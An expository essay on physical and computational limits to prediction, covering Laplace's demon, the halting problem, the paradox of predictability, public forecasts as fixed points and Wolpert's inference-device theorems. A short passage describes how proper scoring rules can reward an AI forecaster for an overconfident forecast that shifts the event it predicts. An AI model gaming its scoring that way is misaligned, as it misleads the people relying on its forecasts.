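# Limits on Inference by Physical Computers and What They Imply for Autonomous Machines

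## Prediction, computation and autonomy: the basic ideas

Results in physics, logic and the theory of computation limit what a physical system can find out about the world that contains it. Inference here includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature, measuring today's and remembering yesterday's. A physical computer is any physical system that does one of these things, such as a laptop, a weather centre or a brain. Some of the results come from the 1930s work of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who gave computation its standard definition. Others are more recent, chiefly the physicist David Wolpert's theorems, which apply to any device that predicts, observes or remembers. Writers have drawn conclusions about robots and software agents from these results, and some of those conclusions follow much better than others.

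### Laplace's demon

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a thought experiment that still frames the subject. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and can analyze all of it mathematically. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers named it Laplace's demon, though Laplace did not use the word. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence.

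Laplace's model for prediction was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered this forecast confirmed. He thought a single molecule of air follows a path as regular as the comet's, and that its motion looks like chance only because of our ignorance.

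One of Laplace's examples illustrates this view of chance. Of three urns, A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone about to draw from C who knows nothing more should give a black ball a probability of one third. That probability rises to one half if they learn that A holds white balls, and to one if they learn that B does too, although the contents of C never change.

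The thought experiment combines two claims, that the world is deterministic and that a person or machine can work out its future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if and only if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go thereafter. In most deterministic physical theories, the present also fixes the past. Philosophers have often treated determinism and predictability as the same thing, and Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability in 1982.

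For finite agents inside the world, determinism and predictability don't imply each other. A chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, can obey deterministic laws and still be impossible to predict far ahead with finite instruments. The atoms in a lump of radioactive metal may decay at random, yet the time it takes the lump to lose half its activity is predictable.

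The demon also needs information about a very large region to predict even one person's actions. Suppose a woman lingers outdoors tonight because a bright star has caught her eye. A month ago the starlight was still outside the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time did not settle what she would do. If nothing travels faster than light, predicting one person's actions a month ahead requires a complete description of a sphere one light-month in radius, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

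Laplace asserted determinism without proving it. Van Strien argues in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that he based it on general philosophical principles, chiefly that nothing happens without a sufficient reason and that nature changes continuously. The theorem that would have supported it, on when equations of motion have a unique solution, came later. Philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether the actual world is deterministic. Much of the work on prediction assumes determinism anyway, because that is the most favourable case for the predictor.

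### Predicting from outside and from inside

Laplace put the demon nowhere in particular, and this turns out to matter. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write a deterministic universe as a law-like rule $f_L$ that takes the state of the universe at a starting time, $U_0$, to exactly one state $U_t$ at any later time:

$$U_t = f_L(U_0)$$

An external predictor is an observer outside the universe who cannot affect it. With perfect knowledge of $U_0$ and $f_L$, this observer can in principle predict everything that will happen. Rummens and Cuypers take determinism to imply predictability in this sense, and they leave open what sort of thing the observer would be.

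An embedded predictor is a physical system that predicts the universe it is part of, such as a very intelligent person or a very powerful computer. Every real predictor is of this kind. It cannot measure everything with perfect accuracy, and its finite memory cannot store a quantity whose infinitely many digits follow no rule. Rummens and Cuypers argue that even with unlimited precision and computing power, an embedded predictor would fail in some cases, because its prediction is itself a physical event and can affect what happens next. For example, it would fail if it gave its prediction to a contrapredictive device, which does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives.

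That limit depends on the predictor's position. Computation theory gives another limit, which applies to anyone who predicts by calculating. Stating it requires a definition of calculation.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his account of computation on a human clerk, then called a "computer", doing sums on squared paper. The clerk can see only a few symbols at once and has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. At each step the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

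A Turing machine does the same with a paper tape ruled into squares. It scans one square at a time. A finite table lists, for each state of the machine and each symbol it may find, what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. There is nothing else to it. Two lines of such a table suffice to print 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

- In state A: write 0, move right, go to state B.
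- In state B: write 1, move right, go to state A.

Most computer scientists accept that whatever anyone can compute by following definite steps, some Turing machine can compute too. This is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent definition. The thesis equates an informal idea with a formal one, so it can't be strictly proved, but nobody has found a counterexample.

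A Turing machine has unlimited tape and may run for as long as it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some functions it can compute would therefore need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The lack of limits also makes the negative results strong, because if the model is a fair one and even this machine cannot compute something, no computer that anyone builds will compute it.

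Turing also found a way to write any machine's table as a single whole number. For a small machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, the number has 47 digits. One universal machine can read such a description from its tape and carry out the computation it describes. A program can therefore take another program, or a copy of its own text, as input. The next proof relies only on this fact.

The halting problem is the question whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose someone has written a program H that settles every such question. H takes the text of any program and any input, and after a finite time it answers, always correctly, "stops" or "runs for ever". With H in hand, it is easy to write a second program, D:

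1. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong, so H cannot exist.

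This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a general method by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the method predicts. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts, in the same order, across the top. Each cell records whether that program stops when given that text. D reverses every entry along the diagonal, so it differs from each program in the table on that program's own text. But if H existed, D would be a program with its own row, and it would have to differ from itself, which is a contradiction.

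Turing asked a slightly different question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. He noted that the quickest proof may leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a slower one. He described a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order, tests whether each one describes a machine that prints for ever, and copies one digit from the output of each machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own number. To find the digit it should copy, it must work out what it is about to print, which depends on that same digit. It gets stuck there, so it does not print for ever. But if the test worked, every stage would finish and the machine would print for ever, so the test cannot give a correct answer about this machine. Turing used this result to prove that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print the symbol 0.

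A Turing machine is a simple deterministic system. Its table fixes every step, so anyone who has the table can predict the next one. Still, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a Turing machine will ever stop. D doesn't need an outside observer to tell it a prediction, because it contains its own copy of H.

### What "undecidable" means

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, published by the logician H. G. Rice in 1953, extended this limit from stopping to other properties of programs. The result, now called Rice's theorem, is that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It must also concern which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how the program is written or how long it takes. The theorem therefore does not cover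 whether a program's text contains the word "if", which is easy to decide by reading it, or whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, which is easy to decide by running it for that many steps.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it takes a number and returns its square. Suppose one could. For any program A and any input, we could write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then squares whatever number the user supplied. The new program squares numbers if and only if A stops on that input, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Much the same construction works for every other non-trivial property of what a program computes.

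In these theorems, "undecidable" describes a class of questions rather than any one program. It means that no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. Whether a particular program halts can be obvious, as with one that prints "hello" and stops. For any single program and input, either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though people may not know which. For a finite list of programs, a finite table of answers is enough. Undecidability arises only when one algorithm has to cover infinitely many cases.

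Each program still either stops on a given input or does not, just as urn C holds black balls or white ones whatever anyone knows about it. Halting is confirmable, meaning that some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that halts and never does so for one that does not. The procedure is to run the program and output "yes" if it stops. No procedure can do this and also identify every program that will run forever.

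The halting theorem and Rice's theorem are worst-case results. They show that every proposed method fails on some program, but not how often such programs occur among the ones people write. They also allow for a checker that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is always right when it answers "yes" or "no". Concluding from these theorems that nobody can judge a particular program therefore requires a further premise about that program.

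### Two senses of autonomy

People call a machine autonomous in two different senses. Operational autonomy is acting without step-by-step human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has it because it finds its way round the furniture and returns to its charger while the owner is at work. Turing's paper contains a simple version of the idea. An "automatic machine" goes from step to step by its table alone, whereas a "choice machine" sometimes has to stop until an external operator makes a choice. The automatic machine needs less direction, but that hardly gives it purposes of its own.

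Self-government is acting on reasons or aims that are the agent's own. A nurse who refuses an order because she judges that it would hurt the patient governs herself, and she can fairly be asked to answer for the refusal. This sense of autonomy is tied to free will and responsibility, and it is the one that makes determinism alarming. If events before the nurse's birth determined her refusal, she may seem not to have governed herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this worry comes from determinism itself and does not depend on whether any demon can or does predict the refusal.

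For machines, all this leaves three questions:

- What can a machine know about a world that it is part of, including itself and other machines?
- If nobody can predict what a machine will do, does that make it autonomous in the sense of self-government, or only hard to forecast?
- Can anyone rule out that a machine will do harm, given that no algorithm judges the behaviour of every program?

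## Why a predictor inside the world can be defeated

Even in a deterministic world, a simple machine can defeat a predictor that has every relevant fact and unlimited computing power. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they debated it often in the 1960s and 1970s. Rummens and Cuypers later reduced it to a few equations, which make it easier to see which assumptions matter.

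### The paradox of predictability

Someone asks the predictor what another physical system will do at a later time, when it can do only one of two things, 0 or 1. The other system might be a person voting no or yes in a referendum. At a fixed time before the vote, the predictor must print 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. If P is the number on the slip and A is the action, the predictor succeeds when

$$P = A$$

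The paradox needs two more conditions. Under the revelation condition, the other system receives P before it acts. Under the contrapredictivity condition, it then does the opposite, so that A = not-P. Together they turn the predictor's task into

$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution. If the predictor prints 0 the action will be 1, and if it prints 1 the action will be 0.

A contrapredictive device is easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds the box a prediction of which light will flash, it flashes the other one. Any physical system that computes a function with two possible values could do this, so determinism doesn't rule such boxes out.

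Something definite must still happen. Suppose the predictor prints 0 by default whenever it finds no solution. Then the prediction P is 0 and the action A is 1. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor's operator, can work out beforehand that the action will be 1. But if the operator overrode the rule and printed 1, the action would be 0. The operator can therefore know the action in advance but cannot print it on the slip without making the prediction false.

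An external predictor has no such trouble. Rummens and Cuypers show why by counting equations. The starting state of the universe, U₀, fixes both the number on the slip and the action, through two law-like rules g and h. The external predictor's own forecast, P*, is not an event in the universe, so it adds a third unknown:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P^* = A$$

These three equations always have a solution. With the default rule, it is P = 0, A = 1 and P* = 1. For the embedded predictor, the last equation becomes P = A, which leaves three equations in only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine P and A, so the third may or may not hold.

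When the action depends on the prediction P through some rule f, a correct prediction must satisfy P = f(P), which is possible for some rules but not others. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a fatalist device that always acts in line with the revealed prediction, so both 0 and 1 are correct. A contrapredictive device does the opposite of what is predicted, so neither 0 nor 1 is correct.

Most predictions avoid this problem because they barely affect what they predict. An astronomer's calculations exert a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but it is far too small to matter. Predictions about people, however, can change what those people do. Ismael points out that published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and that traders act on one another's predictions.

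### Earlier versions of the argument

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. As Rummens and Cuypers read him, two of his three arguments assume limits on what a machine can store or describe about itself. The paradox is stronger because it holds even for a predictor with unlimited capacity. Popper's remaining argument used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness result that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine whether its information was consistent, and inferred that the machine could not predict whether it would ever answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could refuse mathematical questions and print an error message, which anyone could predict.

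In the default case, the laws fix both the slip and the action, and the prediction still fails. A failed prediction therefore does not support the conclusion that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, which Takács attributes to Popper in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*.

Donald MacKay, who wrote on the subject from 1957, assumed that the brain works as mechanically as a clock and that a computer could read its state without disturbing it. Even then, telling the person the computer's prediction would change the brain state the computer had based it on. MacKay held that a free choice is therefore "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he used an odd standard of truth, under which a prediction is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. Under that standard, no statement about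 a future human action is either true or false.

Takács adapts MacKay's argument to a man called Peter, who reads his own predicted decision from a monitor. Reading it changes Peter's brain, so the prediction may be out of date by the time he acts. This is too weak to support Takács's intended conclusion that no physical agent can predict itself, because a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If the monitor predicts that he will order coffee, and he wants coffee, he will probably order it.

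In 1965 Michael Scriven dropped the condition that the prediction be revealed to the person. He assumed that the person wants to defy the prediction and has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so the person can work out the prediction privately and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, because the available information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

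Rummens and Cuypers accept that the embedded predictor fails here, but they argue that its information is sufficient for a correct prediction. An external predictor with the same information could deduce what the embedded predictor will print and what the person will then do. The person could not defy this external predictor by the same method, because its forecast equals A, and defying it would require the person to do the opposite of what they actually do.

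P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans came closest to the modern version in 1970. They wrote a self-referring equation much like P = f(P) and noted that a programmer could easily make a computer contrapredictive. But they framed the argument around the brain state of the person being predicted, because they were arguing against MacKay.

### Why speed, information and free will don't matter

Several philosophers in the early debate, including David Lewis and Jane Richardson, treated the paradox as a race between the predictor and the device. The predictor first settles on 0, calculates that the device will respond with 1, and secretly switches to 1. But the device can calculate that switch, the predictor can calculate the device's new response, and so on, so whichever calculates faster wins.

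The printing deadline gives the device a fixed interval to read the one symbol on the slip and reverse it, so the predictor's speed doesn't matter. Without the deadline, a very fast predictor could win by waiting until the device had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly counts as prediction, since the forecast would come almost at the same moment as the event. Speed does matter in Scriven's version, where the person has to finish copying the predictor's calculation before acting.

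More information doesn't help the predictor. With a complete wiring diagram of Ismael's box, it could only confirm that whichever colour it names will be wrong. The box defeats predictors without having free will, so defeating a predictor is not evidence of free will.

### Rival explanations

Everyone in this debate agrees that three things cannot all happen, but they disagree about why. The three are that the predictor makes a correct prediction, someone feeds that prediction to the device, and the device works properly.

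Rummens and Cuypers' explanation is that an embedded prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael says similarly of a computer that describes the world it belongs to, "By saying things, the computer is doing things". This explains why an external predictor is safe and why keeping the prediction secret usually helps. But a prediction can be defeated only when the predicted event depends on it in the wrong way. The operator's private belief that the action will be 1 is also a physical state, in the operator's brain, yet it is correct.

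Ismael's 2019 paper adds a different explanation. She defines a natural oracle as an embedded system that can predict everything in its universe from knowledge of the past, and argues that determinism does not make such a system possible. She starts with a comparison to a time travel case from the philosopher of physics John Earman, in which a rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the probe's arrival turns the switch on. The rocket then fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. Avoiding such contradictions requires ruling out some starting conditions that would otherwise be acceptable. Ordinary deterministic laws in a world without time travel need no such restrictions, but pairing a natural oracle with a contrapredictive device seems to require them. Ismael infers that something was wrong with the oracle.

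In Newtonian physics, she argues, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because a body missing from the list could always exert a force and change the outcome. A predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and it can't learn this by observing one thing after another. In special relativity, as with the woman and the star, the device's action can also depend on events too distant for information about them to have reached the predictor yet.

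This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's demon could live inside the universe, but it explains the red and green box less well. Nobody needs to know the state of the universe to predict the box, and Ismael herself notes that predicting it is easy when the input is someone else's prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that a predictor could guess that its list was complete. Even if the guess were right, the device would still defeat the prediction. He also describes a small universe that works like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could apparently survey the whole of it.

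The second half of Ismael's answer deals with the box directly. The problem arises when every route from the past to the event passes through the prediction itself. For example, an oracle asked "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no". If the question asks about "yes" instead, either answer will be right.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox can be resolved without denying natural oracles. In their example, I cannot correctly predict that you will eat eggs tomorrow if hearing my prediction makes you choose something else. A correct prediction would be incoherent in this case whether or not determinism is true, and the example involves no oracle. The same contradiction would arise for a being that never calculated anything and received its information from the future. On this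 view, an oracle could know everything about the box and still be unable to give it a correct prediction, much like the operator with the default rule.

Dorst grants that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know why, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only shows it is true. He defends an answer that Ismael (2016) gave in *The Paradox of Predictability*, before she changed her mind. The answer depends on what laws of nature are. Many philosophers think that laws govern events, so they are already in force when the predictor starts work. Humeans, named after David Hume, think that laws only summarise everything that ever happens.

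Dorst imagines finding a stone tablet on which God has written the whole future in plain English. You read from it which light the box will flash, and a friend feeds your reading to the box. If the box works, you must have misread the tablet, however carefully you checked. Dorst finds this mysterious, and thinks governing laws would leave us in the same position. He argues that the mystery goes away if laws are summaries. The prediction and the box's response are then part of what the laws summarise, so the box can ensure that any law used to make the prediction was not a true law. He compares this to naming a tune by playing a note on the piano, when the note becomes part of the tune.

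Dorst accepts that this solution works only if facts about the future don't exist yet, a view that fits badly with relativity. The solution also seems to misidentify the problem. Dorst assumes that the predictor could calculate correctly and asks which of its premises must be false. But the calculation must account for its own result and for the box's reaction to that result. If the predictor must print whatever it calculates, there is no correct answer for it to reach, whatever laws of nature are.

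Victor Gijsbers also attributes the problem to the calculation, and connects it with the halting problem. In Takács's account of his argument, a system that can run the same algorithm as a predictor can find out what the algorithm predicts and do the opposite, just as program D does with its copy of H. This can happen even if the predictor reveals nothing and is outside the universe, because a demon there that used the same algorithm would get the same wrong answer.

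This corrects Rummens and Cuypers on one point. A predictor outside the universe can still be defeated if something inside can copy its method in full. But the argument covers fewer cases than Takács suggests when she writes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. The halting theorem is a worst-case result, and many deterministic systems are easy to predict. For an event with a deadline, an external predictor could also use a calculation that nothing inside could finish in time. The red and green box involves no undecidable question, since a two-row table describes it completely.

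A predictor inside the world therefore faces two separate obstacles. An event can depend on the predictor's output, as with the box, or on a copy of its calculation, as with Scriven's defiant person and program D. Garrett and Joaquin's logical point and Rummens and Cuypers' account of causes together seem enough to explain the box.

### Public forecasts that come true

If forecasts can change what people do, it may look as though nobody could ever publish a correct one about people who react to it. Two economic papers of 1954 showed otherwise. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, P is now the published forecast of a price, p is the price that results, and a reaction function R connects them:

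$$p = R(P)$$

A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, a value for which R(P) = P.

Suppose that the price of wheat, in dollars a tonne, will be 120 minus half the price that farmers expect. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. With no public forecast, they expect last year's price of 100, so the new price will be 70. An economist who predicts 70 and tells nobody will be right. If she publishes 70 and the farmers believe her, they will plant less and the price will be 85. If she publishes 85, the price will be 77.50. But if she publishes 80, the price will be 120 − 40 = 80, and her forecast will be correct.

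A solution had to exist. A forecast of 0 would be 120 too low, and a forecast of 120 would be 60 too high. The error changes smoothly between these forecasts, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Grunberg and Modigliani's general result needs only that R is bounded and continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. They and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers several quantities at once. It guarantees, for example, that any continuous rule that sends each point of a solid ball to a point of the same ball leaves at least one point where it was.

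The farmers in this example do react against the forecast, since a higher forecast produces a lower price. The economist can still forecast correctly because the price changes continuously with the forecast, so the two are equal at some value. A contrapredictive device can output only 0 or 1 and always outputs the one that was not forecast, so no forecast of its output can be correct.

Letting the predictor state probabilities does not always help. Suppose a box flashes green whenever the forecast probability of green is 50% or less, and red whenever it is higher. Any forecast up to 50% makes green certain, and any higher forecast makes it impossible, so no forecast is accurate. If the box instead flashed green at random, with a probability of 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

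Crowds of contrary people can be easier to forecast than one contrary machine. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Suppose 1,000 drivers each avoid a bridge if the forecast number of cars is above a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly. A forecast of N cars then brings out 1,000 − N, so a forecast of 500 is correct. If every driver had the same limit of 500, a forecast of 500 or fewer would bring out all 1,000 and a higher one would bring out nobody, so no forecast would be correct. Brouwer's theorem also assumes quantities that vary continuously, but cars and votes come in whole numbers, so with 1,001 drivers and evenly spread limits, the best forecast would miss by one car.

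The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the wheat example, suppose each farmer expects the average of last year's price and the published forecast. A forecast of 80 now leads to a price of 75, and the correct forecast is 76. In Palacio-Vera's own model, a forecaster can publish a correct prediction without knowing how many people will believe it, provided that a correct private prediction is possible, the group has a significant share of hermits, and people revise their expectations after each mistake. When everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if no private one could be.

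In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a more complicated economy, in which people trade many goods under uncertainty. He found that even if such an economy is otherwise well-behaved, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy does not reliably lead to a fixed point either. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises this problem for AI systems that make predictions. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with no influence on the event does best by giving its honest probability. One example is the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that announcing a probability q makes the event's real probability 0.3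 + 0.5q. The only fixed point is a forecast of 0.6, which matches the probability it produces and has an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing certainty raises the real probability to only 0.8, yet the average penalty falls to 0.20. The overconfident forecast scores better because it makes the event less uncertain.

A machine can also make its own forecast come true. A heating controller might display a forecast of 20°C and then adjust the boiler until the room reaches it. An adaptive controller, which corrects its model of the room as it runs, need not even know in advance how the room will respond. Such controllers show that acting on a prediction does not always upset it, though MacKay was right that it can. Controllers still have limits, and Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives some of them, along with limits on prediction, observation and memory, from the fact that the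 device is part of the universe it makes inferences about.

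## Wolpert's inference devices and the question each one gets wrong

David Wolpert's main theorem covers any physical system that answers yes-or-no questions about the past, present or future of the universe it belongs to. The theorem doesn't depend on a contrapredictive device, which defeats a predictor by reacting to its forecast, and it applies even if nobody hears the forecast.

*Physical limits of inference* begins with what observation, prediction and memory have in common. In each, someone prepares a device, perhaps by aiming a telescope, loading a program or typing a query into an archive, and later the device, together with whoever reads it, arrives at an answer. They differ mainly in when the event in question happens. A predicted event comes after the answer, an observed event shortly before it, and a remembered event before the device was prepared. Wolpert's model includes the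 setup and the answer but leaves out the timing of the event.

The model starts with U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history u is a complete account of what happens everywhere and at all times, and it obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. Three things depend on which history is the actual one:

- The setup, X(u), is the way someone has prepared the device, including the question it has to answer.
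- The conclusion, Y(u), is the answer, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".
- The quantity, Γ(u), is what the question is about, such as the temperature in Oslo at noon tomorrow.

An inference device is just a pair (X, Y), where X is its setup and Y is its conclusion. Like the temperature, both depend on the history of the universe, because the device and its user are part of it. Wolpert requires only that the conclusion be "yes" in some histories and "no" in others, and that the quantity being inferred have at least two possible values.

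### Probes and weak inference

A device that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still deal with a quantity that has many values, by taking them one at a time. A probe is a question of the form "Does Γ have the value γ?", and its correct answer is

$$f_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A quantity that can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000 therefore has 1,001 probes. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is some setup x such that

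$$Y(u) = f_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) \quad \text{in every history } u \text{ with } X(u) = x$$

The setup can differ for each probe, but it has to guarantee the right answer, not just produce it in the actual history. Wolpert pictures a malicious demon who picks the probe and a scientist who then picks the setup.

Take a rain sensor with a lamp and a two-way switch. In position a, the lamp answers the question "Is it raining?", and in position b it answers "Is it dry?". Suppose there are only four possible histories:

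| History | Switch (X) | Weather (Γ) | Lamp (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | rain (+1) | on (+1) |
| 2 | a | dry (−1) | off (−1) |
| 3 | b | rain (+1) | off (−1) |
| 4 | b | dry (−1) | on (+1) |

With setup a, Y equals Γ in both histories, so the lamp shows the correct answer to the probe "Does Γ equal +1?". With setup b, Y equals −Γ in both histories, which is the correct answer to "Does Γ equal −1?". Those are the only two probes, so the sensor weakly infers the weather.

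Neither switch position fixes whether the lamp is on. This is typical of observation, since preparing to look at the sky does not determine the weather. In forecasting, however, the program and its data usually fix the output. A device whose setup fixes its output needs at least three setups to infer anything. With only two, one would always give "yes" and the other always "no", and they could answer every probe correctly only if the quantity being inferred never varied.

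### Why no device infers its own conclusion

Now let the quantity be the lamp itself, so that Γ = Y. As with Ismael's oracle, only the question about "no" causes trouble. The lamp answers "Is the lamp on?" correctly in every history, but to answer "Is the lamp off?" correctly it would have to satisfy

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

Neither +1 nor −1 satisfies the equation. More switch positions wouldn't help, because the equation fails in every history. The argument doesn't depend on lamps or rain, so it holds for all inference devices. For every device, then, there is a yes-or-no quantity that it does not infer, which is the negative half of Wolpert's Proposition 1. Wolpert (2017) gives this short proof in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* and calls the result the first Laplace's demon theorem.

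The equation has the same form as P = not-P in the paradox of predictability, except that the reversal comes from the question rather than from a second machine.

The positive half of Proposition 1 implies that for any single quantity, some device infers it, provided there are at least three possible histories. With only two, a device that answered both probes of a yes-or-no quantity correctly would have to give the same answer in both histories, which the definition rules out.

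### A prediction about the state of the universe

The question a device gets wrong need not mention the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe has to finish a prediction at 11 o'clock about the state of the universe at noon. Let G be the set of all possible 11 o'clock states in which the computer's display reads +1, and let H be the set of noon states that the states in G evolve into under the laws of physics. In *Physical limits of inference*, the computer has to answer the question "Will the state of the universe at noon lie outside H?"

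If the display reads "yes" at 11 o'clock, the universe is in G and will be in H at noon, so the right answer was "no". If the display reads "no", the universe is outside G and will be outside H at noon, so the right answer was "yes". The second case requires laws under which two different states never develop into the same one, as in classical mechanics. Otherwise, a universe whose display read "no" might still end up in H, and the answer would be correct.

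Extra running time would not help the computer, nor would perfectly regular physical laws or the ability to solve the halting problem. These make it easier to find a right answer, but both of the available readings are wrong. Telling the computer the answer doesn't work either. Suppose someone knows that the universe will lie outside H at noon and puts this fact into the program. The universe will lie outside H only if the display does not read "yes", so the information is correct only if the computer does not report it.

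The same construction works for observation and memory. Here the laws carry G back to an earlier time, such as ten o'clock, and the question is whether the universe was outside the resulting set at that time.

Wolpert argues that Laplace could not escape this limit by building a second demon to handle the question the first one gets wrong, and an overseer to choose the right demon for each question. Laplace, the demons and the overseer would together form one larger device with its own conclusion, and that device would also get some question wrong.

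Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because even a clockwork universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts everything in it. The sense is limited because the question the computer gets wrong is about its own answer. Membership of H depends entirely on what the display read an hour before noon, although it appears to be a fact about the world at noon. The result also does not apply to an external predictor, because that predictor's conclusion is not part of any history in U.

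### How much the theorem rules out

Proposition 1 is a worst-case result. It shows that a device fails to infer one question, which comes from its own conclusion, but there may be no others. The rain sensor's four histories can be split into two groups in seven ways, which gives seven yes-or-no quantities if a question and its opposite count as one. The sensor infers only the weather, because Y must match Γ in one of its two setups and be the opposite of Γ in the other. A device with the same lamp but a separate setup for each history would infer six of the seven, missing only the state of its own lamp.

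Wolpert concedes that although the limits are unavoidable, "often they are not relevant", since people usually want a device to infer a particular set of quantities. For example, Proposition 1 does not rule out a perfect tide predictor. The proposition's positive half also allows one device to infer a collection of quantities, provided that each still varies within some smaller set of histories.

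But the positive half guarantees very little. Suppose Ann, Bob or Carla will win an election, and each wins in exactly one possible history. Suppose also that a device has a different setup in each history, and concludes "no" if Ann or Bob wins and "yes" if Carla wins. For the question "Will Ann win?", the setup that occurs only in the history where Bob wins gives the correct answer, "no". For "Will Bob win?", the setup that occurs only where Ann wins does the same. For "Will Carla win?", either of these setups works. The device weakly infers the winner, even though it answers "no" to all three questions and no voter could learn the result from it. Wolpert's proof uses a device of this kind.

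An appendix to *Physical limits of inference* explains that weak inference is a very lenient standard. A device need not register which question it is answering, and it can be the entire universe. Its errors may also cancel out, as when a scientist misreads a dial that is wrong by the same amount in the other direction. This leniency makes Proposition 1 stronger, because a stricter definition can only reduce what a device infers. It also means that proving some device infers a given quantity is hardly evidence that anyone could build a useful one.

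The 2017 paper sets a stricter standard, called physical knowledge. To know that Γ has the value γ, a device must weakly infer Γ and must also, within some set of histories, answer "yes" to the question about γ and "no" to the questions about other values. The election device never knows in this sense that Ann has won. Because physical knowledge requires weak inference, the limit still holds, and every device has some quantity whose value it never knows.

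### Guarantees and degrees of accuracy

To weakly infer a quantity, a device must be right every time it is used, in every history that physics allows. A rain sensor that fails once in a thousand uses therefore doesn't weakly infer the weather, though most people would still find it useful. Failing to infer a quantity can mean anything from occasional errors to constant ones.

Wolpert also defines a graded measure for when the histories have probabilities. For each probe, take the best setup and subtract the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of a right one, then average over the probes:

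$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\gamma} \max_x \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y f_\gamma(\Gamma) \mid X = x \,\right]$$

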